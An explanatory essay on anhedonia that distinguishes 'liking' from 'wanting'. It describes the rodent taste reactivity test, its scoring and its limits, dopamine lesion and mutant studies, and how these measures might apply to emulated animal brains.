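# Liking and wanting as separate measures of anhedonia: taste reactions, effort tasks and emulated animals

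## Anhedonia and the two losses it can name

Anhedonia is a reduced interest in rewards or a reduced pleasure from them. It is best known as a symptom of depression, but clinicians also report it in schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and several other conditions. Neuroscientists study it in rats and mice, which cannot describe what they enjoy, so researchers have to judge from behavior. This can be hard, because a rat that never crosses its cage to get sugar may still lick its lips as a healthy rat would when an experimenter runs a sweet solution into its mouth through a fine tube. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats like this, which had lost nearly all the dopamine (a chemical messenger) in parts of the forebrain. They never sought food, drink or any other reward, but they reacted normally to sweetness once it was in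 the mouth.

Anhedonia can mean that a reward no longer pleases an animal or that the reward no longer moves the animal to go and get it. Suppose a rat stops going to get sugar, but its mouth movements when it tastes sugar are still normal. Someone who watched only how it behaved in the cage would probably think it had lost its pleasure in sugar, though its mouth would show nothing wrong. Calling the rat anhedonic does not settle the question, because the word covers both kinds of loss.

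### 'Liking', 'wanting' and learning

A reward is anything that an animal will ordinarily approach, work for or consume, such as food, water, sex, company or a drug. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, sorts the processes behind reward into three kinds. 'Liking' is the brain's hedonic (pleasantness-related) reaction to a reward as the animal receives it. 'Wanting' is incentive salience, the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on attention and action. Reward learning is the process of learning which cues predict a reward and which actions bring one. For example, after food has followed the click of a feeder several times, the click catches a rat's attention and draws it towards the tray.

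In ordinary life, 'wanting', 'liking' and learning happen so close together that they are hard to tell apart. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, place them on a cycle of seeking, consuming and being sated. 'Wanting' dominates while the animal seeks, 'liking' dominates while it consumes, and learning can go on throughout. A hungry person smells bread, goes to find it, enjoys a slice and remembers the bakery. Trouble with any one step can leave the person without bread. Similarly, a rat that never connects a lever with sugar will not press it, however much the rat 'likes' sugar, and an experimenter who counts presses may mistake this failure of learning for a loss of interest.

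Berridge uses quotation marks to distinguish two senses of the same words. Liking and wanting without the marks mean felt pleasure and ordinary conscious desire, while 'liking' and 'wanting' refer to processes that researchers can detect in behaviour or in the brain, and that the subject may or may not feel. A researcher can therefore report that a rat 'likes' sugar without claiming or denying that the rat feels pleasure. Berridge thinks that people share many emotional processes with other animals, and that these processes can run with or without awareness in both. Without the quotation marks, readers would take a record of tongue movements as a report of enjoyment.

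'Wanting' needs the quotation marks even more than 'liking' does, because wanting something in everyday English usually involves having some idea of what one is after and why. Berridge contrasts incentive salience with this considered desire, which rests on memories of how good a thing was and beliefs about what will get it. One of Berridge's examples comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who offered children a choice between one marshmallow immediately and two if they could wait a few minutes. A child who decides to wait has a considered desire for two marshmallows and could explain it. Waiting becomes much harder when a marshmallow is on the table in front of the child, and some children turned away from it or told themselves it was only a photograph. Seeing the marshmallow doesn't change the terms of the bargain or, presumably, the child's opinion of them, but it does increase the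 marshmallow's pull.

The pull depends on the state of the body as well as on the cue. Pastries tempt a shopper more before lunch than after it, so Berridge thinks it can be unwise to shop while hungry. The pull can also be entirely separate from considered desire, and Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this possibility. A person may sincerely wish to give up a drug and may no longer expect to enjoy it much, but may still feel an intense urge to take it when something in the street brings it to mind. In the opposite case, which is closer to anhedonia, someone believes that a walk would be pleasant and has nothing against going, but stays in the chair.

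Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and the dopamine neurons most relevant here send fibres forward from the midbrain. A main target of those fibres is the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front part of the brain, which sends much of its output to the neighbouring ventral pallidum. In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge, thought dopamine was the mechanism of pleasure, so they were surprised when a rat without it still licked its lips. Berridge now argues that the dopamine projections serve 'wanting', while 'liking' depends on opioids and some related messengers acting at small sites scattered through several regions, including the accumbens and the ventral pallidum. Because the two processes share some of the same structures, knowing that a drug acted "in the accumbens" is not enough to tell which one it changed.

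### The dispute over the word

The French psychologist Théodule Ribot introduced the term *anhedonia* in the 1890s for patients who could find no pleasure in anything. Its clinical meaning has since widened. In *Reconsidering anhedonia in depression*, Treadway and Zald (2011) point out that the 2000 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defined it as diminished interest *or* pleasure. A patient could meet the criterion by no longer caring about a hobby, or by still pursuing it but not enjoying it. The standard diagnostic interview covered both in a single question. Treadway and Zald suspect that this reflects an old assumption that people pursue the same things they enjoy, so it hardly matters whether one asks about interest or pleasure.

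Treadway and Zald think the distinction between lost pleasure and lost motivation matters a good deal. If two patients carry the same label for different reasons, researchers who pool them will look for one mechanism where there may be two, and their results will disagree with those of a study that recruited a different mixture. Dopamine is their main example. Some evidence linked depression to impaired dopamine function, at least in a subgroup of patients. Treadway and Zald argue that the impairment weakened these patients' motivation, and that this was missed because the definition of the symptom mixed motivation with pleasure. The evidence had naturally been read as showing a lost capacity for pleasure, but by 2011 most researchers had given up the idea that dopamine is mainly about pleasure.

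Their remedy was to split the term. Consummatory anhedonia is a reduced hedonic reaction to a reward that the person or animal has obtained. Motivational anhedonia is a reduced readiness to pursue a reward or work for it. Treadway and Zald acknowledge a clinical precedent. In the 1980s, the psychiatrist Donald Klein noticed that many depressed patients seemed to enjoy readily available rewards, yet complained bitterly that they felt no desire to obtain them. These patients apparently still thought the rewards worth having and were bothered that they didn't feel drawn to pursue them, as one would expect if their considered desires had persisted after they lost their 'wanting'.

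Treadway and Zald intended the two forms to correspond "roughly" to 'liking' and 'wanting', and neither match is exact. Clinicians usually assess consummatory anhedonia by asking patients how much they enjoy things, but this measures felt pleasure, and 'liking' may go unfelt. Motivational anhedonia is defined by what a person is ready to do, and a person may be unready for reasons other than weak 'wanting', such as overestimating the effort or thinking the reward unlikely. Treadway and Zald partly accounted for this with another term, decisional anhedonia, for an impaired ability to balance costs against benefits when choosing among rewards. They allowed that it might overlap with the other two.

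Other researchers keep Ribot's meaning. Der-Avakian, Barnes and colleagues (2016), in *Translational Assessment of Reward and Motivational Deficits in Psychiatric Disorders*, define anhedonia as loss of pleasure and name the other deficits separately. Before a person can enjoy a reward, they write, the person must anticipate it, judge its value against that of other rewards, work out the effort it will take, become motivated to act, and learn from earlier occasions. A fault at any of these points can keep someone away from a reward they would have enjoyed, and a careless observer will mistake this for a loss of pleasure. On this view, the wide definition makes the same mistake, because it uses "motivational anhedonia" for a deficit that leaves pleasure intact.

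Rømer Thomsen and colleagues broaden the definition further than Treadway and Zald do. They would count an impairment of 'wanting', 'liking' or learning as a form of anhedonia, whether or not the patient is aware of it. Treadway and Zald would say that the rat that will not cross its cage for sugar has motivational anhedonia, while Rømer Thomsen and colleagues would say it has one of several subtypes. Under the older definition, its refusal to seek sugar is not evidence of anhedonia, and its normal lip-licking gives some reason to doubt that it has any.

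No agreement has followed. In January 2026, 24 researchers, industry scientists and people with experience of mental illness met to discuss the state of the field. In the resulting paper, *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, Penninx, Kas and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to move from the generic label towards more precise terms for separate mechanisms. They note that anhedonia in the wide sense overlaps with apathy, whose core is a lack of motivation, although some people have one condition without the other. To settle the terminology, they recommend a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in repeated rounds until their views converge. Such a study might be useful, because their own paper uses the terms inconsistently. Its introduction follows the usual practice of using "anticipatory" for reduced wanting and "consummatory" for reduced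 liking, but a later passage swaps the two.

"Anticipatory anhedonia" is an ambiguous term. Some authors use it for a loss of motivation, and others for a loss of anticipatory pleasure, the enjoyment of looking forward to something. Treadway and Zald doubted that anticipatory pleasure is the same as being motivated to get the thing. For example, a person can enjoy looking forward to a holiday but never book it.

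The choice of definition also affects measurement. In *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, a philosophical study of how psychiatrists measure anhedonia, Montero-Espinoza (2025) argues that the same person can count as anhedonic or not depending on which questionnaire the clinician picks. The psychologist Loren Chapman and colleagues designed one well-known set of scales to exclude what they regarded as a depressive type of anhedonia. Two papers on "anhedonia" may therefore be about rather different people.

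Much of this dispute is about words, and either convention would work if everyone kept to it. The older one makes clear which loss is meant, but the broader sense is now built into diagnosis and most of the recent literature, and it is probably too late to withdraw it. The workable course is to let "anhedonia" alone cover both losses, and to add "consummatory" or "motivational" only where there is evidence for one of them in particular. Under either convention, evidence that an animal seeks less is not enough to show that it enjoys less.

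### An emulated animal that seeks less

That step is also tempting when the animal is software. A brain emulation is software meant to reproduce a particular brain's function from its measured structure and physiology. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the basic plan: scan one brain in great detail, build a model from the scan, and run it on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, it should behave essentially as the original brain did.

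They distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match outward results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction and define an emulation as producing the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, down to some chosen level of biophysical detail. A programmer could draw a cartoon rat that licks its lips whenever the program registers "sugar", but the licking would only reflect the programmer's choices and would not be evidence of 'liking'. In an emulated rat, the licking would have to come from modelled neurons that stand in for the taste pathways, the accumbens, the ventral pallidum and other structures, so it could be evidence about the state of the modelled brain, much as it is in a living rat.

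The quality of that evidence depends on how accurate the emulation is. Zanichelli and colleagues, who put work on the mouse brain at the proof-of-concept stage in 2025, treat a model's accuracy as separate from whether it qualifies as an emulation. Whether such a system would feel anything is another question. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulator detailed and correct enough to produce the "phenomenological effects" of a mind, by which they mean conscious experience.

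An emulated mouse could press a lever for sugar less often than the living mouse did before the scan for several reasons. The modelled dopamine system may be too weak, so the lever and the sugar barely attract the mouse. The sites that generate 'liking' may be modelled incorrectly, so sugar produces no hedonic reaction. The mouse may not have learned what the lever does. Or it may not be hungry, because its simulated body sends the wrong signals.

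This raises two questions. The first is which component of reward each test captures. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (Gencturk and Unal, 2024) explains that the construct validity of a behavioural test depends on whether it effectively measures the construct it is meant to measure. For example, a count of lever presses clearly measures lever pressing, but researchers need an argument to treat it as a measure of pleasure.

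The other question, a moral one, is which loss would matter for an emulated animal's own sake if it seeks less reward. A mouse that has lost only its 'wanting' might still enjoy sugar as much as before when someone supplies it, assuming it can enjoy anything. A mouse that has lost its 'liking' might keep pressing the lever for something that no longer gives it pleasure. Bringing food to the first mouse could make up for much of its loss, but would not restore the second mouse's pleasure.

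## How the taste reactivity test works

Much of the evidence about 'liking' in rats comes from the taste reactivity test, in which an experimenter runs a solution into an animal's mouth and scores the movements of its mouth, face and paws. Researchers used it to show that rats without dopamine still 'like' sugar.

### Tube, mirror and camera

*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes the procedure. While a rat is under anaesthetic, a surgeon implants a thin plastic tube, or cannula, on each side of its head. The tube opens into the mouth beside the first upper molar, where a Teflon washer holds it in place. From there it runs up under the cheekbone and comes out at the top of the head, where dental cement anchors it to screws in the skull. In that study, testing began on the eighth day after surgery.

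On a test day, the experimenter connects the cannula to an infusion line, puts the rat in a transparent chamber and gives it five minutes to settle. One millilitre of solution then flows into its mouth over one minute. The rat can move freely and usually keeps its mouth towards the floor, so a video camera with a close-up lens films its reflection in a mirror beneath the clear floor. Berridge and Robinson gave each rat one infusion a day for nine days. Each rat received three solutions three times each, which were sucrose at about the strength of a soft drink, sucrose more than three times as strong, and bitter quinine.

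The method has changed little since then. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) also infused one millilitre over a minute and filmed from below, at 30 frames a second. They used much weaker sucrose (1%), presumably to leave room for a drug to increase the reactions. Other laboratories vary the timing. In *The ratio of propylene glycol to glycerol modulates nicotine taste and reward*, rats received 20 four-second infusions during a 45-minute session. In *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice*, Tanaka and Tanabe (2026) gave mice a two-minute infusion. The mice stuck out their tongues at sweet saccharin and flailed their forelimbs at quinine.

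### Scoring a minute of video

A rat can move its tongue in and out six to eight times a second, so one complete movement takes up only four or five frames of video recorded at 30 frames a second. Because nobody can count these movements reliably at normal speed, Berridge and Robinson's scorers watched the recordings at a tenth of normal speed or slower, sometimes frame by frame.

They sorted the reactions into three categories. The hedonic category consists of rhythmic tongue protrusions, straight out along the midline; lateral tongue protrusions, out to the side; and paw licks, in which the rat holds its forepaws to its mouth and licks them. According to Murata and Berridge, sweet tastes typically produce rhythmic protrusions in bouts of up to several seconds. Very palatable tastes can also produce longer bouts of lateral protrusions and even paw licking, which may continue for half of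 the one-minute infusion.

The best-known aversive reaction is the gape, a wide, triangular opening of the mouth. When rats taste something bitter, they also rub their chins on the floor, shake their heads, flail their forelimbs, wash their faces and tread with their paws. Berridge and Robinson counted bouts of walking as aversive too. Their neutral category included rhythmic mouth movements in which the tongue does not come out, and letting the solution drip from the mouth.

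How a reaction is scored sometimes depends on what the rat does next. Alone, face washing counts as aversive and paw licking as hedonic, but a rat that switches between them with gaps of less than a second is probably grooming. Berridge and Robinson scored that sequence as neutral.

The scorer then turns the movements into numbers. Because some reactions come singly and others come in long, rapid bouts, Berridge and Robinson counted each gape, chin rub and lateral tongue protrusion as one event, but divided the long bouts into time bins. The bin for rhythmic tongue protrusions was two seconds, so a single protrusion and a continuous two-second series each scored 1, while a series lasting three or four seconds scored 2. The bin for paw licks and rhythmic mouth movements was five seconds. A bout of face washing, forelimb flailing or walking scored 1 however many quick movements it contained.

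Here is an invented record of a rat's reactions to one minute of a bittersweet solution:

| What the rat did | Individual movements | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic tongue protrusions, one 4-second bout | 28 | 2 | Hedonic |
| Lateral tongue protrusion | 1 | 1 | Hedonic |
| Paw licks, one 7-second bout | 40 | 2 | Hedonic |
| Gapes | 6 | 6 | Aversive |
| Chin rubs | 2 | 2 | Aversive |
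| Forelimb flails, one bout | 5 | 1 | Aversive |
| Rhythmic mouth movements, one 9-second bout | 60 | 2 | Neutral |

With the bins, the hedonic score is 5 and the aversive score is 9. Counting individual movements instead gives 69 hedonic and 13 aversive ones, which would suggest that the rat mostly 'liked' the solution. That is hard to reconcile with the rat gaping six times in a minute. The raw count is misleading because eleven seconds of licking add more movements than all the other reactions combined.

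The bin lengths are a convention, however, and changing them could change the result. If the scorer used one-second bins for both tongue protrusions and paw licks, the hedonic score would rise to 12 and again exceed the aversive score. Drawing strong conclusions from whether one rat's hedonic total is larger than its aversive total is therefore risky. It is safer to compare scores that follow the same rules, such as the hedonic scores of the same rats with and without a drug.

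### Why the solution goes straight into the mouth

In most other tests of reward, the animal has to cross a cage, press a lever, choose between two bottles or at least lick a spout to get the reward, so weaker 'wanting' can lower its score. In the taste reactivity test, the sugar arrives whatever the rat does, and the rat doesn't even have to swallow it.

This was much of the reason for inventing the test. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, recalled the problem he and Ralph Norgren faced in the 1970s. When a treatment made rodents eat less, scientists often could not choose between several possible explanations because the treated animals never approached or sampled the food. Putting the food in an animal's mouth lets researchers see how it reacts to the taste.

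Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, quote a 1962 report by Teitelbaum and Epstein on rats that had stopped eating after brain damage. When the experimenters gave these rats milk from a medicine dropper, the rats resisted it and let it dribble out of their mouths. The rats therefore reacted badly to food even when they didn't have to go and get it. Grill and Norgren (1978) turned this kind of observation into a method, with a permanent cannula and a catalogue of reactions that other laboratories could score.

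Castro and colleagues argue that taste reactivity can be a better guide to hedonic impact than voluntary eating, or even than the pattern of an animal's licks at a spout, because the animal must first go to the spout and keep choosing to drink. The taste reactivity test still requires the animal to move its mouth and paws, so a drug that made a rat sluggish could lower its hedonic score without changing its 'liking'. This is one reason to test a bitter solution as well as a sweet one. A sluggish rat should gape less at quinine and protrude its tongue less at sugar, whereas a rat that had lost only its 'liking' for sweetness should still gape at quinine as usual.

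Because the rat gets the sugar without seeking it, the score doesn't show whether it would have gone to get any. The test can therefore provide evidence of consummatory anhedonia, but motivational anhedonia has to be studied with other methods.

### Rats, monkeys and newborn babies

Castro and colleagues trace the test to the early 1970s, when Jacob Steiner described the faces that human infants make at different tastes, and Grill and Norgren soon adapted it for rats. Newborns are useful because adults can fake a smile or hide their disgust. Berridge and Robinson point out that babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they could have learned to control their expressions.

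Apes and monkeys react to sweet and bitter tastes in similar ways, both as infants and as adults. The more distantly a primate is related to humans, the less its expressions resemble human ones. Rats share fewer details, but they also gape at bitter tastes and rhythmically protrude their tongues at sweet ones. Castro and colleagues add horses and mice to the species with related reactions, and regard many of these movements as homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor.

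The timing of the movements supports this. A gape or tongue protrusion lasts longer in larger species, and its duration follows the same mathematical relation to adult body weight in rodents and primates. Infants move at the pace typical of their species even though they are much smaller than adults, so the pace can't simply result from the size of the jaw and tongue and seems to come from the brain.

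Newborn rats also react differently to different tastes. In *Behavioral displays to gustatory stimuli in newborn rat pups*, experimenters put single drops of sucrose, saccharin, citric acid, quinine or water on the lips of 90 pups in their first four days of life and filmed each pup for a minute. Five judges who did not know which taste a pup had received agreed that certain movements were more common with some tastes than with others. A rat therefore needs little or no experience of food to produce at least some of these displays.

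These comparisons make it reasonable to treat a rat's tongue protrusions as the same kind of reaction as a baby's. But they don't show that either feels pleasure, and a movement that is present at birth and widespread among mammals might be only a reflex to sugar.

### The same taste in a different body

If the reactions follow palatability (how pleasant a taste is to this animal at this time), the score for the same solution should change when the animal's needs or experience change. The score should always stay the same if the reactions are only reflexes to particular chemicals.

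Different chemicals can produce the same reactions. Castro and colleagues note that sucrose and dilute salt taste different but produce similar hedonic patterns, and that rats prefer both to water. Quinine and very concentrated salt both produce aversive patterns, and rats avoid both. This suggests that the reactions reflect liking, but a rat might simply have one set of reflexes for several chemicals. Keeping the chemical the same and changing the animal is more informative.

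Berridge tested how rats in five states of hunger and satiety reacted to sweet, bittersweet and plain water. Rats that were full of calories made fewer hedonic reactions than normal. Rats that had gone 48 hours without food made more, but rats that had gone 24 hours did not. A day is a long fast for a rat and should make it more eager for food, so the hedonic score does not simply measure hunger.

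*Taste reactivity in satiated, ready to eat and starved rats* compared freely feeding and deprived animals. As the time without food increased to most of a day, rats turned more persistently towards the source of an attractive taste, but they did not necessarily become harder to distract once the taste was being presented. The paper warns against general claims about hunger that ignore where the rat is in its cycle of meals, whether it 'likes' the taste, and whether the taste is on its tongue or only expected. Reactions can also change from one minute to the next as a rat feeds, so two laboratories that test "hungry rats" may be testing animals in different states.

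Hunger can also change whether a rat accepts a taste. Grill and Norgren found in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness* that food-deprived rats swallowed a solution they had rejected when full. Rats whose brainstem had been cut off from the forebrain did the same, so this change does not show that the forebrain is evaluating the taste.

Salt produces a more dramatic change, because the reaction reverses. A 3% salt solution is nearly as salty as the sea, and rats normally gape at it and avoid drinking it. Castro and colleagues write that when rats are short of salt, or when researchers use hormones to give them an appetite for it, they approach and drink the same solution and respond to its taste with the hedonic reactions they would usually make to sugar.

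The reverse happens when a rat learns that a pleasant taste is followed by illness. Berridge and Robinson gave seven healthy rats a sweet mixture of saccharin and the carbohydrate Polycose, which the rats had never tasted. Their reactions to the first infusion were strongly hedonic. Immediately afterwards, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They repeated this pairing twice, at two-day intervals, and gave the mixture again two days after the last injection. Eight rats that had lost most of their dopamine went through the same procedure. In both groups, hedonic reactions fell (p < 0.01) and aversive reactions rose steeply (p < 0.001).

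The learning experiment is in some ways better evidence than hunger or salt loss. Depriving an animal of food or salt changes its body in many ways, perhaps including how strongly a taste registers on the tongue. In the learning experiment, the final infusion came two days after the last injection and differed from the first infusion mainly in the rat's history with the taste. However, every rat received the lithium straight after the mixture, so three bouts of nausea might have made the rats wary of anything that came through the tube. Giving another group the same injections at an unrelated time would have tested for this. Castro and colleagues cite several other experiments in which a learned aversion turned hedonic reactions to a sweet taste into aversive ones.

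The scores follow what the taste is worth to the animal at the time, at least for the tastes and states researchers have tried. Fixed reflexes to chemicals can't easily explain all these results, especially the salt result, because a rat that needed salt would have to swap one set of reflexes for its opposite.

### Practical limits

The test works only for things that can be put in the mouth, so it cannot show whether a rat has stopped enjoying company, sex or play. What many depressed people say they miss is closer to these pleasures than to sugar. A normal reaction to sucrose is good evidence that 'liking' for sweet tastes is intact, but weaker evidence about 'liking' for other things.

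It also requires surgery, and the tubes don't last. The nicotine study limited each rat to eight sessions because longer testing led to more failed catheters and animals lost from the study. This limits how many doses or solutions a researcher can compare in one animal.

Scores are often low. In Berridge and Robinson's first experiment, the healthy rats averaged only 3.3 hedonic reactions to sucrose. Half a minute of continuous paw licking scores 6, so one long bout in one rat can noticeably change the average of a small group. Pleasant solutions also sometimes produce aversive reactions. The same rats averaged 1.4 aversive reactions to the weaker sucrose, though they made none to the stronger one. One infusion in one animal is therefore an unreliable basis for conclusions.

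Watching nine one-minute infusions for a single rat takes an hour and a half, because the scorer plays them at a tenth of normal speed. The scorer also has to decide whether the tongue came out far enough to count as a protrusion or whether the rat only moved its mouth. Researchers disagree about how to classify mouth movements. Some treat them as neutral, as Berridge and Robinson did, while others count them as reactions to pleasant tastes. A rat's "positive" score in one laboratory may therefore include movements that another laboratory would leave out.

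### Automated scoring

Software could make scoring faster and more consistent, and several groups have recently built systems to analyze rodents' faces. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Valence Code*, filmed mice whose heads were held still while they ran on a floating ball. The mice received sucrose, dilute salt, a bitter solution or an electric shock to the tail. The researchers trained a neural network on 29,100 images from ten mice. In trials kept out of the training, it identified the stimulus correctly 93% of the time, compared with 21% when they shuffled the data.

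This is impressive, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of a taste reactivity score. The network identified which of several stimuli a mouse had received, and one of them was an electric shock, which is presumably easy to tell apart from sugar. A researcher studying anhedonia needs to know whether a mouse 'likes' the same sugar less than it did last week. The network's few mistakes are also a problem for this purpose, because they were mainly confusions between the bitter solution and dilute salt, which the researchers had chosen as a pleasant taste.

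Chen and colleagues tested whether faces revealed more than the stimulus. They built average "positive" and "negative" faces, then injected mice with drugs. After lithium chloride, the mice's faces came to resemble the negative average over the next half hour. After alcohol they moved towards the positive average, and after salt water they changed little. The lithium result is encouraging because the mice had nothing in their mouths to react to. The alcohol result is harder to interpret because it depends on the assumption that the injection was pleasant.

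Ear movements were especially informative in these mice, although the standard taste reactivity categories don't include the ears. It is unclear how far to trust them. *DRD1 and DRD2 dopamine-sensitive neurons in the central amygdala respond differently*, a mouse study published in July 2026, cites earlier work in which sucrose and quinine produced similar facial expressions, mainly in the position of the ears. In the study's own experiments, both tastes made the pupils dilate, a common sign of arousal. A program that relied on ear position or pupil size could misclassify a strong reaction as a pleasant one.

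Better cameras may help with this. Daruwalla and Nozal Martin (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2026) describe a system that combines six synchronised views of a mouse's face and tracks 27 points on it. In freely moving rats, as in the standard test, *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) used software to track the nose and forepaws from below. Both moved more when the rats had quinine in their mouths than when they had sucrose. But this measures how much a rat moves, and a rat that is enthusiastically licking its paws moves them too. To replace a human scorer, the software would have to distinguish paw licking from flailing.

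## Experiments that change wanting or liking alone

If 'liking' and 'wanting' are separate processes, experimenters should be able to change one in an animal without changing the other. Most attempts have involved dopamine, and they began as tests of a theory that did not allow for such a separation.

### Wise's hypothesis

Around 1980 the psychologist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine makes rewards pleasant, an idea that became known as the anhedonia hypothesis. Wise, as quoted by Berridge and Robinson, described dopamine synapses as the place where sensations become "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria or 'yumminess'". If he was right, a drug that blocks dopamine should take the pleasure out of food, sex and other drugs, and out of the cues that signal them.

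Wise's hypothesis fitted a good deal of evidence. Pimozide and haloperidol, which block dopamine receptors, make rats eat less and work less for food, and clumsiness does not fully explain the change. Rats whose dopamine neurons have been destroyed with the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine (6-OHDA) can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless someone feeds them through a tube. Berridge and Robinson point out that these findings support the hypothesis only if animals always want things exactly as much as they like them.

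Recordings from dopamine neurons did not establish whether dopamine produces pleasure. In untrained monkeys, the neurons fired when a pleasant drink reached the mouth. After a light had repeatedly come before the drink, they fired at the light and often did not respond to the drink. This would be odd for a pleasure signal, but a defender of Wise could argue that the light itself had become pleasant. Berridge and Robinson concluded that researchers would have to change dopamine and then measure hedonic reactions directly.

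Some researchers had already tried this with drugs, and at first they disagreed. Parker and colleagues reported that the dopamine blocker pimozide gradually weakened rats' hedonic reactions if a taste continued for more than a few minutes. The two sides then re-examined the question together and did not replicate the crucial result. According to Berridge and Robinson, by 1998 every laboratory that had studied the question agreed that dopamine blockers do not shift taste reactions towards aversion. Wise had by then withdrawn the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure.

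### Rats that had lost their dopamine

A lesion is a harsher test than a drug, which blocks only some of the receptors for some of the time. In an earlier lesion study by Berridge and Robinson, rats stopped eating but still reacted normally to tastes. However, the rats had lost only about 85% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large structure next to the nucleus accumbens, and nobody had measured dopamine in the accumbens. The remaining dopamine might have been enough for pleasure. For their 1998 study, Berridge and Robinson therefore injected a toxin where the dopamine fibres to both structures run close together.

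They gave 6-OHDA to 28 rats and a harmless solution to ten controls. Two of the lesioned rats died and four began to eat within a week, which left 22 for testing. Only 12 of these still refused all food when testing ended, 17 days after surgery, and the published results cover those 12 alone. The experimenters kept them alive by putting liquid food into their stomachs. Afterwards they measured the dopamine in each brain and picked out two subgroups with the deepest losses. The group of three in this table is part of the group of eight, which is part of the 12:

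| Lesioned rats | Number | Dopamine lost from the neostriatum | Dopamine lost from the accumbens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that never resumed eating | 12 | 90% | 74% |
| More than 98% lost from the neostriatum | 8 | 98.8% | 85.0% |
| More than 99% lost from both | 3 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The 12 lesioned rats made about as many hedonic reactions to sucrose as the controls. Both groups made more to the stronger solution than to the weaker one, so the lesioned rats were still sensitive to sweetness. The group of eight averaged more hedonic reactions than the controls, 5.9 against 3.3 (p < 0.05). Quinine produced the same mostly aversive reactions with or without the lesion.

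These reactions also suggest that paralysis didn't cause the rats' refusal to eat. The rats moved their tongues, mouths and forepaws normally, and in other studies rats with similar lesions groomed themselves at least as much as healthy rats. Lesions like these do impair movement, but these rats could make many of the movements that eating requires.

Berridge and Robinson reported on fewer than half of the rats they had lesioned. Dropping the others probably worked against their conclusion, though dropping animals after surgery can badly distort a study. They dropped rats that ate, regardless of how they reacted to sugar. If Wise had been right, the rats that refused food for longest should have lost the most pleasure, and a sample of only those rats should have shown anhedonia especially clearly.

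Hunger is a bigger worry. The lesioned rats were tube-fed and given extra food when they lost weight, while the controls presumably ate freely. A long enough fast increases hedonic reactions, so if the lesioned rats were hungrier, this could have hidden a small loss of 'liking'. It might also explain why the group of eight scored higher than the controls. Hunger is less likely to have hidden a complete loss, since it would have had to restore the reactions to normal.

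The objection about leftover dopamine also applies to all but the three most depleted rats. Refusing food was an imperfect sign of dopamine loss, because the 12 rats still had about a quarter of the normal amount in the accumbens. Even the group of eight had 15% left there, the same proportion that critics had complained about in the neostriatum.

Those three rats did not share the raised scores of the larger subgroup, but their hedonic reactions were not suppressed either. They made slightly more aversive reactions than the controls to the weaker sucrose (3.0 against 1.4) and none to the stronger. If hedonic reactions needed dopamine in these structures, rats with almost no dopamine there should have made almost no hedonic reactions, so even three rats are strong evidence against Wise's hypothesis. But they can't show that losing dopamine has no effect on 'liking', because a moderate reduction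 could easily go unnoticed in a group this small.

Another of the study's experiments suggests how easily a large change can fail to reach statistical significance when there are few rats. Diazepam (Valium) makes healthy rats eat more and increases their hedonic reactions to sweet tastes. Berridge and Robinson gave it to seven lesioned rats that had gone four weeks without eating and to five controls. The rats first received four daily doses so that the sedative effect would wear off. Diazepam increased hedonic reactions to sucrose by similar amounts in both groups (p < 0.05). In the three most depleted rats, the average rose from 4.65 to 14.3, but this increase was not statistically significant.

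The diazepam result also suggests that whatever produces 'liking' was still working, and adjustable, in lesioned rats that would not eat. Their taste reactions changed when they were given diazepam, which makes food more palatable, and when they learned to associate a sweet taste with nausea. If their tongue movements had been a fixed routine that any sugar would set off, the drug would not necessarily have changed them.

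### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Geneticists have also produced mice that cannot make dopamine. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* notes that these mice starve to death even when highly palatable food is available. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, found that such mice still preferred sucrose to water. This preference cannot be attributed to dopamine left over after an incomplete lesion, because the mice had none to begin with.

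A preference is weaker evidence about 'liking' than a taste reaction, however, because the mouse has to go to a bottle and choose it. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms*, a review of research on Parkinson's disease, found no clear pattern across studies that tested whether animals with dopamine lesions preferred sucrose to water. It suggests that differences in procedure may be partly responsible, as some studies deprived the animals of food and water first, and some offered the sucrose for one hour while others offered it for a whole day.

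Dopamine loss may remove more than 'wanting' in the mice. The title of the viral restoration study indicates that returning dopamine signalling to the dorsal striatum (the upper part of the neostriatum) restored instrumental conditioning, or learning to act for a reward. A mouse that doesn't work for food may therefore have a problem with learning, 'wanting' or both. The distinction matters less for the question of anhedonia, since neither problem is a loss of pleasure.

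### More 'wanting' without more 'liking'

If dopamine produces 'wanting' and not 'liking', raising it should make animals pursue sweets more keenly without enjoying them more. Peciña and colleagues tested this in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), using mice with a mutation affecting the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears dopamine away after neurons release it. The mutants had 10% of the normal amount of transporter and, as a result, 70% more dopamine outside their neurons.

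They ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the far end, they left the start box sooner, paused less often, ignored distractions better and took a more direct route. But when Peciña and colleagues scored their facial reactions to sucrose, they showed no stronger hedonic reactions than ordinary mice, so someone who had watched only the runway test could easily have concluded wrongly that they liked sugar more.

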